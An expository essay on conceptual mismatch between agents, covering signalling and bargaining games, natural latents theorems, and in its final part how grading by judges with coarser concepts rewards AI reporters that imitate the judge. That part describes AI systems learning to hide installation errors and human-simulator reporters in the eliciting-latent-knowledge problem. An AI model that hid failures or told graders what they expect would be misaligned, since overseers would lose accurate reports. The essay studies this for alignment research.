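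A hearer can also tell that something is missing when a word is unfamiliar, but not when a familiar word is used with a different meaning. Swapped labels, like "red" and "blue" in the earlier example, are easy to repair only if somebody can tell the agents about the swap. Agents who learn only from the outcomes of single exchanges have to unlearn each link between a word and its meaning separately, and a swap is one of the worst cases for them.

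According to Koçak and Puranam, clashes are likely to be hardest to recover from when agents use the same labels but developed their codes in different task environments. The Army and the Air Force fit this description. Both used "AOR", but they had learned it in different jobs, and nothing about the term would have prompted either to ask what the other meant.

### Bargaining over the boundary

Even when two agents know exactly where their categories differ, each may want the other to be the one who changes. *Bargaining over a common categorisation* (LiCalzi and Maagli, 2015) models this as a game between Primus and Secunda, who each divide a disc into a left and a right region with a straight line. They must agree on one line, so Primus chooses where it meets the top of the circle while Secunda simultaneously chooses where it meets the bottom. Each may pick any point between their two original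 lines, and each wants to minimise the area that the common line classifies differently from their own.

If Primus's and Secunda's original lines do not cross, the two agents disagree about only one region, which one calls "left" and the other "right". Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, and each does best by refusing to move, regardless of what the other does. The common line therefore runs from Primus's original point at the top to Secunda's at the bottom.

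Primus and Secunda do not necessarily lose equally. Suppose their lines are 60 degrees apart at the top, where Primus chooses, and 20 degrees apart at the bottom, and that the parts of the circle they agree to call "left" and "right" are equally long. Primus then gets his way over about 76 per cent of the disputed area. An agent gains more by being stubborn at the end where the lines are further apart.

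If the lines cross, the agents disagree about two regions in opposite ways. Holding firm at the top now makes Primus more vulnerable at the bottom, so both give some ground. LiCalzi and Maagli solve the case in which both lines pass through the centre of the disc at an angle τ to each other. Each agent moves away from their own line by

arctan[sin τ / (√2 + 1 + cos τ)].

When the two agents' lines are at right angles, this angle is 22.5 degrees, a quarter of the way to the other agent's line. The resulting line misses the centre of the disc, so a small triangle that both agents had called "left" ends up in the "right" region. LiCalzi and Maagli call this a *retraction of consensus*.

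Both agents end up worse off than if each had moved halfway. In that case the common line would have passed through the centre, and each would have reclassified 25 per cent of the disc. In equilibrium each reclassifies about 30 per cent, and the extra area is exactly the triangle they had agreed about. Two people who negotiate a definition point by point can therefore give up something that neither wanted to change.

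The game forces the agents to agree on something, but *Meaning Negotiation* points out that in a real negotiation they can also choose to disagree. Two agents who could keep their own boundaries and use a translator might bargain differently. LiCalzi and Maagli's agents also care only about preserving their own categories, not about which boundary would be most useful, so the game doesn't show whether the more useful categories prevail.

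### Merged teams and groups of three

Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer studied clashing codes in a 2003 laboratory experiment on company mergers. Small teams developed their own shorthand for a set of pictures. The experimenters then merged the teams, and performance fell. Participants had expected the merged teams to do better than they did, and they tended to blame members of the other team instead of the conflict between their codes.

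Kosela merged two populations of artificial agents that had learned to communicate separately. The merged population communicated more successfully than agents who had all trained together from the start, and the advantage lasted. This is consistent with the result for people, because the two experiments make different comparisons. A merged team can do worse than it did before the merger and still do better than if everyone had tried to build a common code at once.

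Dialects can develop even in a group of three. In an experiment at two Istanbul universities, two members of each group talked at a time, and one described an abstract figure until the other found it among 16. The pairs in each group took turns over 120 rounds. Afterwards each person privately recorded a description of every figure.

All three people gave different descriptions in 110 of 1,515 cases. In their last round with those figures, pairs had taken an average of 13.9 seconds and made 0.15 mistakes. Where at least two people shared a description, the averages were 11.4 seconds and 0.08 mistakes. (Some figures may simply have been harder to name, which would slow people down and make their descriptions differ.)

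In some groups the third person could listen to the conversation, while in others that person heard a recording of rain. Groups whose members could listen in were more likely to end up with a single description that all three used. Pairs generally learned from what their members had done with the third person, but once every pair had its own description of a figure, the conflicting descriptions slowed everyone down.

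Groups of strangers had particular trouble when one person only sent descriptions, one only received them and one did both. These groups often kept separate codes for different partners. Under Crémer and colleagues' theorem, a common code is the better choice in situations like this one, but these groups had to build one through separate conversations. Given enough time, groups with different arrangements communicated equally well on average, although their codes still differed.

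### Language models that already share a vocabulary

Artificial agents based on language models start with much in common because they learned from similar text, but this doesn't guarantee that they will coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to work together without practising together first. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about which conventions they shared. In one game, the agents knew that revealing their information directly was a safe strategy, but they avoided it because it carried a penalty. Some agents tried to base a convention on the order of the options but didn't agree on what the order was.

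These failures resemble the zeros in the lantern game. Another game had two natural conventions, one based on the meanings of the words and the other on the structure of the game, and agents chose inconsistently between them.

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) tested whether such agents adapt to a particular partner, as people do. In its reference games, one player describes something for the other to identify. The study measured how often a turn contained an expression from a pair's shared vocabulary. For people, the odds of this were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in pairs the researchers assembled from different conversations. The agents showed no such difference. Their turns were also about eight times as long as people's, so some overlap in wording was nearly inevitable.

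The agents succeeded at the task anyway. The paper attributes their similar wording to shared training and long descriptions, not to adjustment during the conversation. A long description can work without a shared convention because the receiver needs to understand only part of it. But if two agents used the same words for categories with different boundaries, adding more of those words might not help. Success between agents with similar training is weak evidence that they could resolve such a difference.

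### Ambiguity as a partial remedy

A machine with many users will meet some who use words differently from it and from each other. USC ISI's *When Probably Isn't Enough* gives the example of a policymaker who takes a system's word for probability to mean a 60 per cent chance when the system uses it for something closer to 80. A more capable model does not necessarily agree more closely with people on what words mean. Both models are now old, but in several cases GPT-3.5 matched people's interpretations more closely than its successor GPT-4 did.

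*Ambiguity Can Compensate for Semantic Differences in Human-AI Communication* uses computational models to argue that a machine should start with a moderately ambiguous code each time it meets a new user. It calls this the "adaptive ambiguity" hypothesis.

The strengths from the colour game show how this could work. Suppose half of a machine's users mean one thing by "AOR" and half mean another. A machine that links the word to the first meaning with a strength of 1 makes no mistakes with the first group but five or six with each member of the second, or nearly three per user on average. A machine that links it to both meanings with a strength of 0.5 has to guess at first and is wrong half the time, but it switches after one failure, so it averages half a mistake per user. Too much ambiguity leads to more mistakes, though. With ten equally strong meanings to eliminate one by one, the machine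 would average 4.5 per user.

In *Signaling Under Uncertainty*, Brochhagen similarly argues that ambiguous language lets agents with different expectations about the context adapt to each other over repeated conversations. This is compatible with Lipman's argument against vagueness, because Lipman compares the best plans of agents who already know how the other uses words. The machine and its new user are still learning this, and ambiguity helps them only while they do.

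Koçak and Puranam identify three ways in which a misunderstanding can do good if nobody corrects it. It can preserve a *truce* between people who would otherwise quarrel. The Hacı Bektaş festival in Turkey, for example, attracts groups with opposed ideologies because each group can interpret the figure the festival honours in its own way. A misunderstanding can also prompt a *search* for new options. Architects in China treated a simplified version of Western postmodernism as a design method instead of a criticism of modernism, which gave them an alternative to modernist and revivalist styles. Finally, a misunderstanding can create *resonance* when listeners find something they already value in a message, although the speaker meant something else.

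These benefits depend on conditions that conflict with each other. A truce lasts only while the parties' actions do not affect each other, because working together would expose the disagreement. An Islamic bank in Germany used green and pictures of date trees, which could suggest either religion or environmentalism, but Koçak and Puranam expect this ambiguity would be hard to sustain if customers who read them differently mixed regularly. Search can still work when coordination fails, and may even require that failure, but it helps only if there are several very different options and nobody knows in advance which is best. The examples are also cases that turned out well, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a misunderstanding is worth keeping.

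## When translation between two agents' concepts can be guaranteed

Two agents can match up their words only if each agent's model contains something for the other's words to refer to. Even when the agents agree about everything they observe, their explanations may have no parts in common.

### What Quine and Davidson left open

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem well known, notably in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975). Two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions but have quite different internal structures. Quine's best-known example, explained in the encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard van Orman*, is about translation. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears and translates it as "rabbit". But the word might mean a temporal stage of a rabbit, which is present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing twice and asking "Is this the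 same rabbit as that?" would not settle the matter, because the question in the speaker's language might mean "Is this a stage in the same series as that?", and the answer would be the same.

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson held that speakers of different languages can share a conceptual scheme if one language can be translated into the other. A completely different scheme would therefore need a completely untranslatable language. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, Davidson found it hard to make sense of such a language, because nobody could judge that its speakers had radically different concepts.

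Partial failure is harder to rule out. Davidson replied that a translator has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time, so a difference in concepts can look like a difference of opinion. If Bob calls 0.55 "low", Alice can suppose either that he draws the boundary for "low" higher than she does or that he has misread the number.

Quine's argument shows that two agents can agree on predictions without sharing concepts, but it does not show what would guarantee that they share them. Davidson's argument suggests that any two languages must have some concepts in common, but we cannot tell from it whether a particular concept is one of them.

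### Two conditions for a guaranteed translation

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) identifies conditions under which an agent can be sure that one of her concepts can be worked out from another agent's. The paper treats a concept as a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity in an agent's model that explains her observations.

Suppose a machine displays a number from 1 to 6 on Monday and another on Tuesday, with all six equally likely each day. The two numbers are always both low (1 to 3) or both high (4 to 6), but are otherwise unrelated. Alice thinks the machine has a hidden switch, set to "low" or "high" for both days. Bob thinks it has a hidden wheel with six positions. In his model, Monday's display shows the wheel's position, and Tuesday's shows a random number from the same half. Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but her latent variable has two values and his has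 six.

Wentworth and Lorell's result uses two conditions on a latent Λ and two parts of the observation, *X*₁ and *X*₂:

- *Mediation*: the parts are independent given the latent, so P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = P(*x*₁ | λ)P(*x*₂ | λ). The latent explains everything that connects them.
- *Redundancy*: each part alone determines the latent, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Alice's switch is one, because either day's number reveals it and nothing else connects the two days. Bob's wheel meets only the mediation condition, because Tuesday's number leaves three possible positions.

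The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. We can prove the exact version in four steps:

1. Work out the redundant latent twice, once from each part of the observation. The two answers always match.
2. Now fix a value of the mediator. The two parts become independent, and so do the two answers.
3. Suppose that, given this value, an answer has probability *p*. The probability that both calculations give it is *p*, because they always match, and also *p*², because they are independent. So *p* = *p*², and *p* must be 0 or 1.
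4. Only one answer is therefore possible for each value of the mediator.

If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is any mediator, Bob's latent determines Alice's. In the example, Bob can infer the setting of Alice's switch from his wheel's position. Alice can't infer the wheel's position from her switch, which leaves three possibilities, so she would need another 1.58 bits to identify it.

Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Alice does not know which mediator Bob uses. He might use *X*₁, as he does when his wheel copies Monday's number, so her latent must be a function of *X*₁. He might instead use *X*₂, so her latent must also be a function of *X*₂. If Alice's concept were "Monday's number is odd", Bob could work it out from his wheel, but an agent with only a low/high switch could not.

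Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's latent is a mediator. A commenter on *Natural Latents* pointed out that without this assumption, we cannot conclude that her latent is natural. For example, a concept that never varies can be worked out from anything, but it explains nothing. Translation is still guaranteed without the assumption if Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator.

If two agents both use natural latents, each can work out the other's, so their concepts differ at most in their labels, as with "red" and "blue" in the earlier example.

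### Coins and gases

Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove an approximate version, in which the uncertainty about the redundant latent given the mediator is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

The error ε_med measures how much of the connection between the parts the mediator leaves unexplained. The error ε_red is the most entropy the redundant latent can still have after we see one part.

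In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median.

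The two medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6 per cent of the time, and the median then has about one bit of uncertainty, which suggests a redundancy error of roughly 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058 bits, so the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and counting them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

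The theorem also depends on how the agents divide up the observation. Suppose the concept is which side the coin favours, and they split the observation into single flips. One flip leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the favoured side, so the bound is about 1.62 bits, which is useless because the concept contains only one bit. Larger batches of flips help because each batch contains enough evidence to settle the question. The agents also have to agree on the split, at least for the part of the world they want to talk about.

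Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, any region with enough molecules gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, so temperature is nearly redundant. The molecules' chaotic motion removes almost every other connection between distant regions, so temperature is also nearly a mediator. If another agent has no concept of temperature, but its concepts fully explain how distant regions of the gas are related, we can approximately work out the temperature from those concepts. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuitive case and do not calculate the errors.

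Unlike temperature, many things people care about can't be inferred from the rest of the system. A crack inside one bolt, for example, may leave no trace anywhere else in the machine. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one commenter noted that ordinary sensors often do not determine the things that matter to people. The dangerous state in the earlier examples could be of this kind. Another agent's model might still represent it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it does.

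### Agents who almost agree

Two real agents rarely make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell's own counterexample, shows that a small difference in predictions, by a standard measure, can make their concepts completely different.

A million random bits go into a channel and a million come out. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies the bits, while Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. This is the average strength of the evidence for one agent's predictions over the other's if the first agent is right. But Alice's latent is the whole million-bit message, and Bob's is empty because he sees nothing to explain. Under each agent's own predictions, their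 latent satisfies the natural latent conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

Alice expects the output to match the input and Bob expects it not to, so I would not say that they almost agree. The main problem is the measure of distance. Their disagreement matters because the proof requires the two calculations of Alice's latent to match according to Bob's model as well as hers, and Bob thinks they almost never will. In the example with the machine, by contrast, Bob could disagree with Alice about how often the numbers are low and still work out her switch, as long as he agreed that both days' numbers always come from the same half.

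One partial remedy is to build the latent by redrawing each part of the observation at random, given all the others. If two agents' predictions are close, the difference between their latents of this kind is bounded, but the bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, and Wentworth and Lorell call it mediocre. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of them says that a version based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction tolerates small disagreements.

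The gap matters most when one agent predicts much better than the other. If the theorem fully covered approximate agreement, it would guarantee that the weaker agent's natural latents have counterparts in the stronger agent's model wherever the stronger agent predicts only slightly better, but not where it predicts far better.

### How much two observers can share

Natural latents may not exist even when the agents agree completely. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates the two conditions to two older measures of shared information. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two observers can both work out with certainty, each from their own observation. We find this by merging overlapping possibilities until none overlap, as we did earlier for two partitions. In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked how much information is needed to explain everything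 that connects the observations. The mutual information is always at least Gács and Körner's quantity and at most Wyner's. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

Even slight noise prevents this. Suppose the machine picks Tuesday's half at random 1 per cent of the time. The two numbers still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative feature can be determined with certainty from each day's number alone, because any Monday number can now occur with any Tuesday number. The approximate theorem still works well. If Alice's concept is "Monday's number is low", Tuesday's number leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it, and so does any latent that fully explains the connection.

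The results are less favourable for precise quantities. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) studies two measurements that follow a joint bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), such as two noisy readings of the same quantity. If a latent explains all of the correlation ρ between them, then even after seeing one measurement, an observer could learn at least

½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits

more about the latent from the other, on average over the two directions.

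| Correlation | Bits the measurements share | Fewest bits that explain the connection | Bits each observer is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 2.12 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.50 |

The missing information approaches half a bit as the measurements become more alike, but it is zero if they are identical. A latent that leaves some of the connection between the measurements unexplained can reduce the missing information. For strongly correlated measurements, the best compromise has about 0.21 bits of each kind of error.

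The half bit can remain even when both agents' estimates are very precise. Suppose two people each see a separate long run of rolls of the same biased die. Each may already know the bias to several decimal places, but seeing the other's run still doubles the evidence and halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information however long the runs are. For Carol's coarser concept of which side came up more often, the second batch left only 0.058 bits of uncertainty. Coarse concepts can therefore be easier to share than precise ones, although they explain less.

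The bias of a coin or die also shows why there are two definitions of a natural latent. No finite number of flips determines the bias exactly, so the bias meets only a looser, "stochastic" definition of redundancy, which requires one batch of flips to provide nearly as much information about the latent as both batches together. The guarantee in the 2025 paper uses the stricter, "deterministic" definition. Wentworth and Lorell had published a proof that a latent of the looser kind always implies one of the stricter kind with at most nine times the error. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, by Alfred and Jeremy, reports finding a fatal flaw in that proof.

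Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, proved the result with help from language models and checked the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker. The total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, which contributors to the discussion reduced to 96. With a factor of 96, a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that the resulting error is at most 0.96 bits, which is little use for a one-bit concept. The best possible factor is at least 1.948 and may be close to 2, so a tighter proof could make the result much more useful in practice.

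### Many concepts at once

A model of the world usually contains many latents, some more general than others. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) describes Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, which covers such models. The theory labels each latent by the set of observations it helps to explain. For any group of observations, we add up the information in all the latents that affect at least one of them. This total is never less than the group's entropy, and a good model keeps it close to that minimum for every group.

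The summary gives an example of 36 points on a plane that form four clusters of the same shape, in two larger groups. A model that generates all 36 points from a single random vector does badly, because it needs the whole vector to explain even one point. A model with separate latents for the groups, the clusters and their common shape does much better.

If two agents' models both reach the minimum for every group, each agent can work out any of the other's latents from its own latent for the same observations and its more general latents. Wentworth and Lorell's result about two agents with natural latents is the special case with a single shared latent. Such perfect condensation is rare, as exact natural latents are, because each observation has to reveal every latent that affects it. For example, a single point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is. Another theorem covers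 imperfect models and allows for information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts.

### A translation that nobody has found

Agents can know that a translation exists without knowing what it is. Suppose Bob knows that his wheel determines Alice's switch, and that three of the wheel's six positions count as "low". There are 20 ways to choose those three positions. Bob would soon find the right one if he heard Alice's word a few times and could read his own latent, the wheel's position, each time. An engineer looking for a person's concept among the millions of numbers inside a neural network starts with neither the examples nor the ability to read the network's latents.

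Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and over which parts of the world, and that this is hard. Adragna objects that there may be far too many candidate latents. All the dogs in a collection share whatever makes them dogs, but the three-legged grey ones share something more, and so might any other subset. Ten dogs form 1,013 subsets of two or more. The theorem does not predict which of these possible concepts an agent will learn or name.

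Another difficulty is deciding when two latents are instances of the same concept. The redness of a marker is plausibly a natural latent over the marker's parts, and the redness of a car over the car's parts. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* addresses what makes them both redness. It proves that a sufficiently robust natural latent over a mixture of several distributions is also a natural latent over each of them, but does not work out how this applies to colour.

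### Mapping one model onto another

An older method constructs a translation but doesn't guarantee that it is good. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its current model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things, the goal may no longer make sense. For example, an agent that is supposed to control temperature by the movement of atoms might switch to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects.

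De Blanc looks for two maps, one from the new model's states to the old model's and one back. The maps can be probabilistic, so one state may correspond partly to each of two others. A computer adjusts the maps so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. These predictions cover what the agent will see and how its actions will change the state.

In the test case, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and then learns that there are five. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The best of ten runs gave this map:

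| New position | Corresponding old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

If the agent's goal was to stand at the right end, it still is. If the goal had been to stand in old position 3, the agent would now prefer new position 4 and value the middle position about half as much. This is reasonable, although the old goal doesn't determine whether "position 3" meant third from the left or second from the right.

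De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds when starting from the old model, where every state returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. It holds much less well when starting from the new model, whose middle position returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28 because the old model has no separate state for it.

The method always produces a map, even when no good one exists, so someone has to judge whether the result is good. It also requires full access to both models, and the agent's sensors and possible actions must be the same in both. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. The natural latents theorem covers agents whose models nobody can read, but it doesn't supply the map.

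### Whether neural networks converge

Different agents might end up with similar concepts even where no theorem guarantees it. Wentworth and Lorell cite several signs of this. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the possible meanings in mind. Researchers have found interpretable features inside neural networks and can sometimes merge separately trained networks into one that works.

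Huh and colleagues proposed the strongest version of the idea, the "Platonic representation hypothesis", in 2024. They argued that neural networks trained on different data, even on images and on text, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. In their comparison, the more capable language models represented similarities between things more like vision models did. But the highest score between the two kinds of model was only about 0.16, where 1 means perfect agreement, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference was noise or something more important.

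Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof of perfect convergence for a simple kind of network, the embedded deep linear network. Two such networks with different widths and depths, trained on different data by the standard method, stochastic gradient descent, learn the same representation in every layer, up to a rotation. Most solutions that fit the data equally well lack this property, so Quine's alternatives exist in these networks, but training does not lead to them. Practical networks are not linear, and the proof suggests at least six ways in which convergence can fail.

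Even if two networks' representations converged perfectly up to a rotation, the networks would still need some translation. They could place all the same things at the same distances from each other and still represent "hot" by different combinations of internal numbers. Similarity scores average over many things, so they can be high even when two networks disagree about a few rare cases.

Wentworth accepts in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* that there might be no faithful mapping between a network's concepts and a person's, though he does not expect this. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, one author also warned that anyone applying the theory directly to language models is probably deeply confused. Evidence that networks resemble each other therefore does not test the theorem. To test it on a particular concept, researchers would have to show that several parts of the data each reveal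 the concept, and that the network's own latents explain what connects those parts.

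## What training by a judge with coarser concepts rewards

Even if a concept in an AI model translates exactly into one of ours, the model may not use it in its answers. Developers train the model by having people or other models grade its answers, and these judges can reward only what they can recognise.

### The reporter as a sender

A *reporter* is an AI model, or part of one, that developers train to answer questions about the information the model has. We can treat the reporter as a sender and the judge who grades its answers as a receiver with a coarser partition.

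Some of the earlier analysis applies directly, because the reporter has information that the judge lacks and its answers are cheap talk. But a sender in a game chooses her messages to further her aims, while training makes a reporter more likely to give the kinds of answer that are graded highly. Its answers can therefore resemble a best response to the judge even if the reporter has no aim. A strategy in a game also specifies a message for every state, whereas a reporter's answers in states unlike those in training depend on how it happens to generalise.

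The payoffs also differ from those in a common-interest game, where both sides gain when the receiver's action suits the state. A reporter's reward depends on the judge's verdict, and the state affects that reward only through what the judge can see. This is true even if everyone involved has good intentions.

Finally, a receiver in equilibrium knows how the sender uses her words, whereas the judge does not know how the reporter uses its words and is grading its answers partly to find out.

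### Five sixths for the truth

Suppose only state 3 of six equally likely states is dangerous. The reporter can tell all six apart. The judge can recognise states 4, 5 and 6 but cannot tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart. The reporter answers "safe" or "danger", and the judge gives it a reward of 1 if the answer matches his own conclusion and 0 otherwise. When the state is 1, 2 or 3, he gives danger a probability of only one third, so he concludes "safe".

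A truthful reporter says "danger" in state 3, and the judge marks it wrong, so it scores 5/6. A reporter that imitates the judge says "safe" in every state and scores 6/6, although it is wrong about state 3. With the earlier payoffs, where a user loses 1 by checking and 10 from an unchecked danger, the user loses 1/6 on average by relying on the truthful reporter and 10/6 by relying on the imitator.

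The imitator still outscores the truthful reporter under softer grading. If the judge marks each answer with the probability he assigns to its being true, the truthful reporter averages 0.78 and the imitator 0.83.

No reward *r*(*m*, *c*) that depends only on the answer *m* and the cell *c* the judge sees can do better than a tie. States 1, 2 and 3 share a cell, so whichever answer earns most in state 1 also earns most in state 3. The judge knows how common the danger is, so he could grade many answers together and require "danger" in a third of the unclear cases. But a reporter that said "danger" in state 1 and "safe" in state 3 would meet that requirement just as well.

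A judge who already knew how each reporter used its words would reverse the scores, but he would also already know which reporter to trust. He would believe the truthful reporter's "danger" and give it 6/6, and he would expect the imitator to be right only five times in six.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove more general results about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and training favours the kind they prefer. If people see only part of what happened, training favours whatever looks best given their beliefs. In one example, an assistant that installs software can hide error messages. Someone who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or concealed a failed installation. If that person assumes it left the computer alone, the assistant learns to hide errors. Lang and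 colleagues also prove that when such training fails to produce the behaviour people really want, the system exaggerates its performance, wastes effort on making a good impression, or both.

### A judge who abstains, checks or learns

The judge could refuse to grade cases he is unsure about, which would leave only states 4, 5 and 6. Both reporters say "safe" in those states and get full marks, so abstaining removes the penalty for telling the truth but does not reward it.

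Inspecting some of the unclear cases can break the tie. Suppose an inspection reveals the true state, and the judge inspects a share *q* of the cases that might be state 1, 2 or 3. If he guesses in the rest, the truthful reporter scores (5 + *q*)/6 and the imitator (6 − *q*)/6, so the truthful reporter scores higher only if the judge inspects more than half of these cases. If he leaves the rest ungraded, any inspection favours the truthful reporter, provided the reporter cannot predict which cases will be inspected.

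The judge could save effort by inspecting only when the reporter says "danger". The truthful reporter would then get full marks, but so would the imitator, because it never triggers an inspection. To favour the truthful reporter, the judge would have to add a bonus for each alarm that proves correct.

If the judge learns to recognise state 3, a reporter that always says "safe" drops to 5/6. But a reporter that imitates the improved judge says "danger" in state 3 and ties with the truthful reporter. These two reporters will differ again when there is another danger the judge can't recognise.

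| What the judge does | Truthful reporter's score | Imitator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses in every unclear case | 0.83 | 1 |
| Leaves every unclear case ungraded | 1 | 1 |
| Inspects a fifth of them and guesses in the rest | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Inspects a fifth of them and leaves the rest ungraded | 1 | 0.94 |
| Learns to recognise state 3 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are shares of the graded answers. In the two rows that include inspections, the imitator gives the answer the judge would have reached without an inspection.

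Developers who know about a judge's blind spot may still be unable to correct for it fully when they interpret his feedback, because his rating of an unclear case reflects only the average value of states 1, 2 and 3. An average of −10/3 fits a loss of 10 in state 1 as well as it fits a loss of 10 in state 3. Lang and colleagues call what the feedback leaves unknown the *ambiguity*. They find that it sometimes vanishes but can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results.

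*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) shows when developers can recover what a judge values. It describes the judge's ontology, the set of concepts he thinks in, as a list of features. He rates what he sees by adding up the values of the features he believes are present. In an early experiment, for example, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the developers know what those people believed, they can attribute that approval to grasping and reward real grasps.

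This works if the judge's beliefs vary enough from case to case. If in every case he believes both that the hand has grasped the ball and that the ball is undamaged, or believes neither, the developers can learn only the combined value of the two features from his ratings. One case in which he believes only one of them is enough to separate the values. The developers do not need an exact list of his features, because they can use another model's features if those translate suitably into his. But the method assumes that everything he values corresponds to some feature in his ontology, so it cannot assign a value to a danger he has no concept of.

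### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model's *latent knowledge* is the knowledge that its outputs do not show. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a reporter to reveal this knowledge when people cannot check the answers.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system protects a diamond. Part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera would show after each possible sequence of actions. The system picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. The video may look just as good if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, but the predictor has to take the swap into account to forecast the video correctly. The developers therefore attach a *reporter* to the predictor and train the reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

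Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the human concept and reads the answer from it. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people distinguish only "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator would find the diamond's position and name the matching category. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

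The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident about what happened. If those people are always right, the two reporters give the same answers and score equally, as they did with the judge who abstains. If the people sometimes make mistakes, the simulator copies them and scores higher, as it did with the judge who guesses.

Translation is harder when the two ontologies do not match. An AI model might represent the world as atoms where people think of solid objects. It might also predict how a society will change without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which the model's concepts have no short description in our terms and are neither more detailed nor more general than ours. Even when a theorem about natural latents guarantees that a translation exists, training may not find it.

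Their version of the problem is deliberately limited to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. This leaves out borderline cases and new concepts, so it excludes most of the earlier examples of shifted boundaries, where a word applies by one side's meaning but not by the other's.

One of their border cases shows what a good answer in a coarser vocabulary might look like. Suppose people blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, while the model has learned about viruses. If ten guests come down with influenza after a party, the model should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people use "miasma" to explain. If someone poisoned the guests, the model should not say this, even though people might conclude from what they saw that miasma was present.

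### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however the predictor represents the world, so they rejected any proposal for which they found a single plausible counterexample. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels what really happened. A simulator of an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong. But a simulator that considered every trick a person could think of would get them right and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

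AI assistants could help people learn the missing physics. However, for some kinds of knowledge, training a network may take far fewer resources than any science that people can follow, so the predictor could still know more than they do. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. That model might lack the concepts of diamonds and robbers, or it might keep the words but change their meanings. Christiano and colleagues consider changing the meanings just as bad as losing the concepts, or worse if nobody notices.

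Other proposals make training favour the translator when both reporters score equally well. One is to favour simpler reporters, since a translator needs only a kind of dictionary while a simulator needs a model of human reasoning. But only the dictionary grows with the predictor's model, so the simulator may be the simpler reporter when the predictor is large enough. Penalising slow reporters has a similar problem, although Christiano and colleagues found that approach more promising because the translator can reuse the predictor's work.

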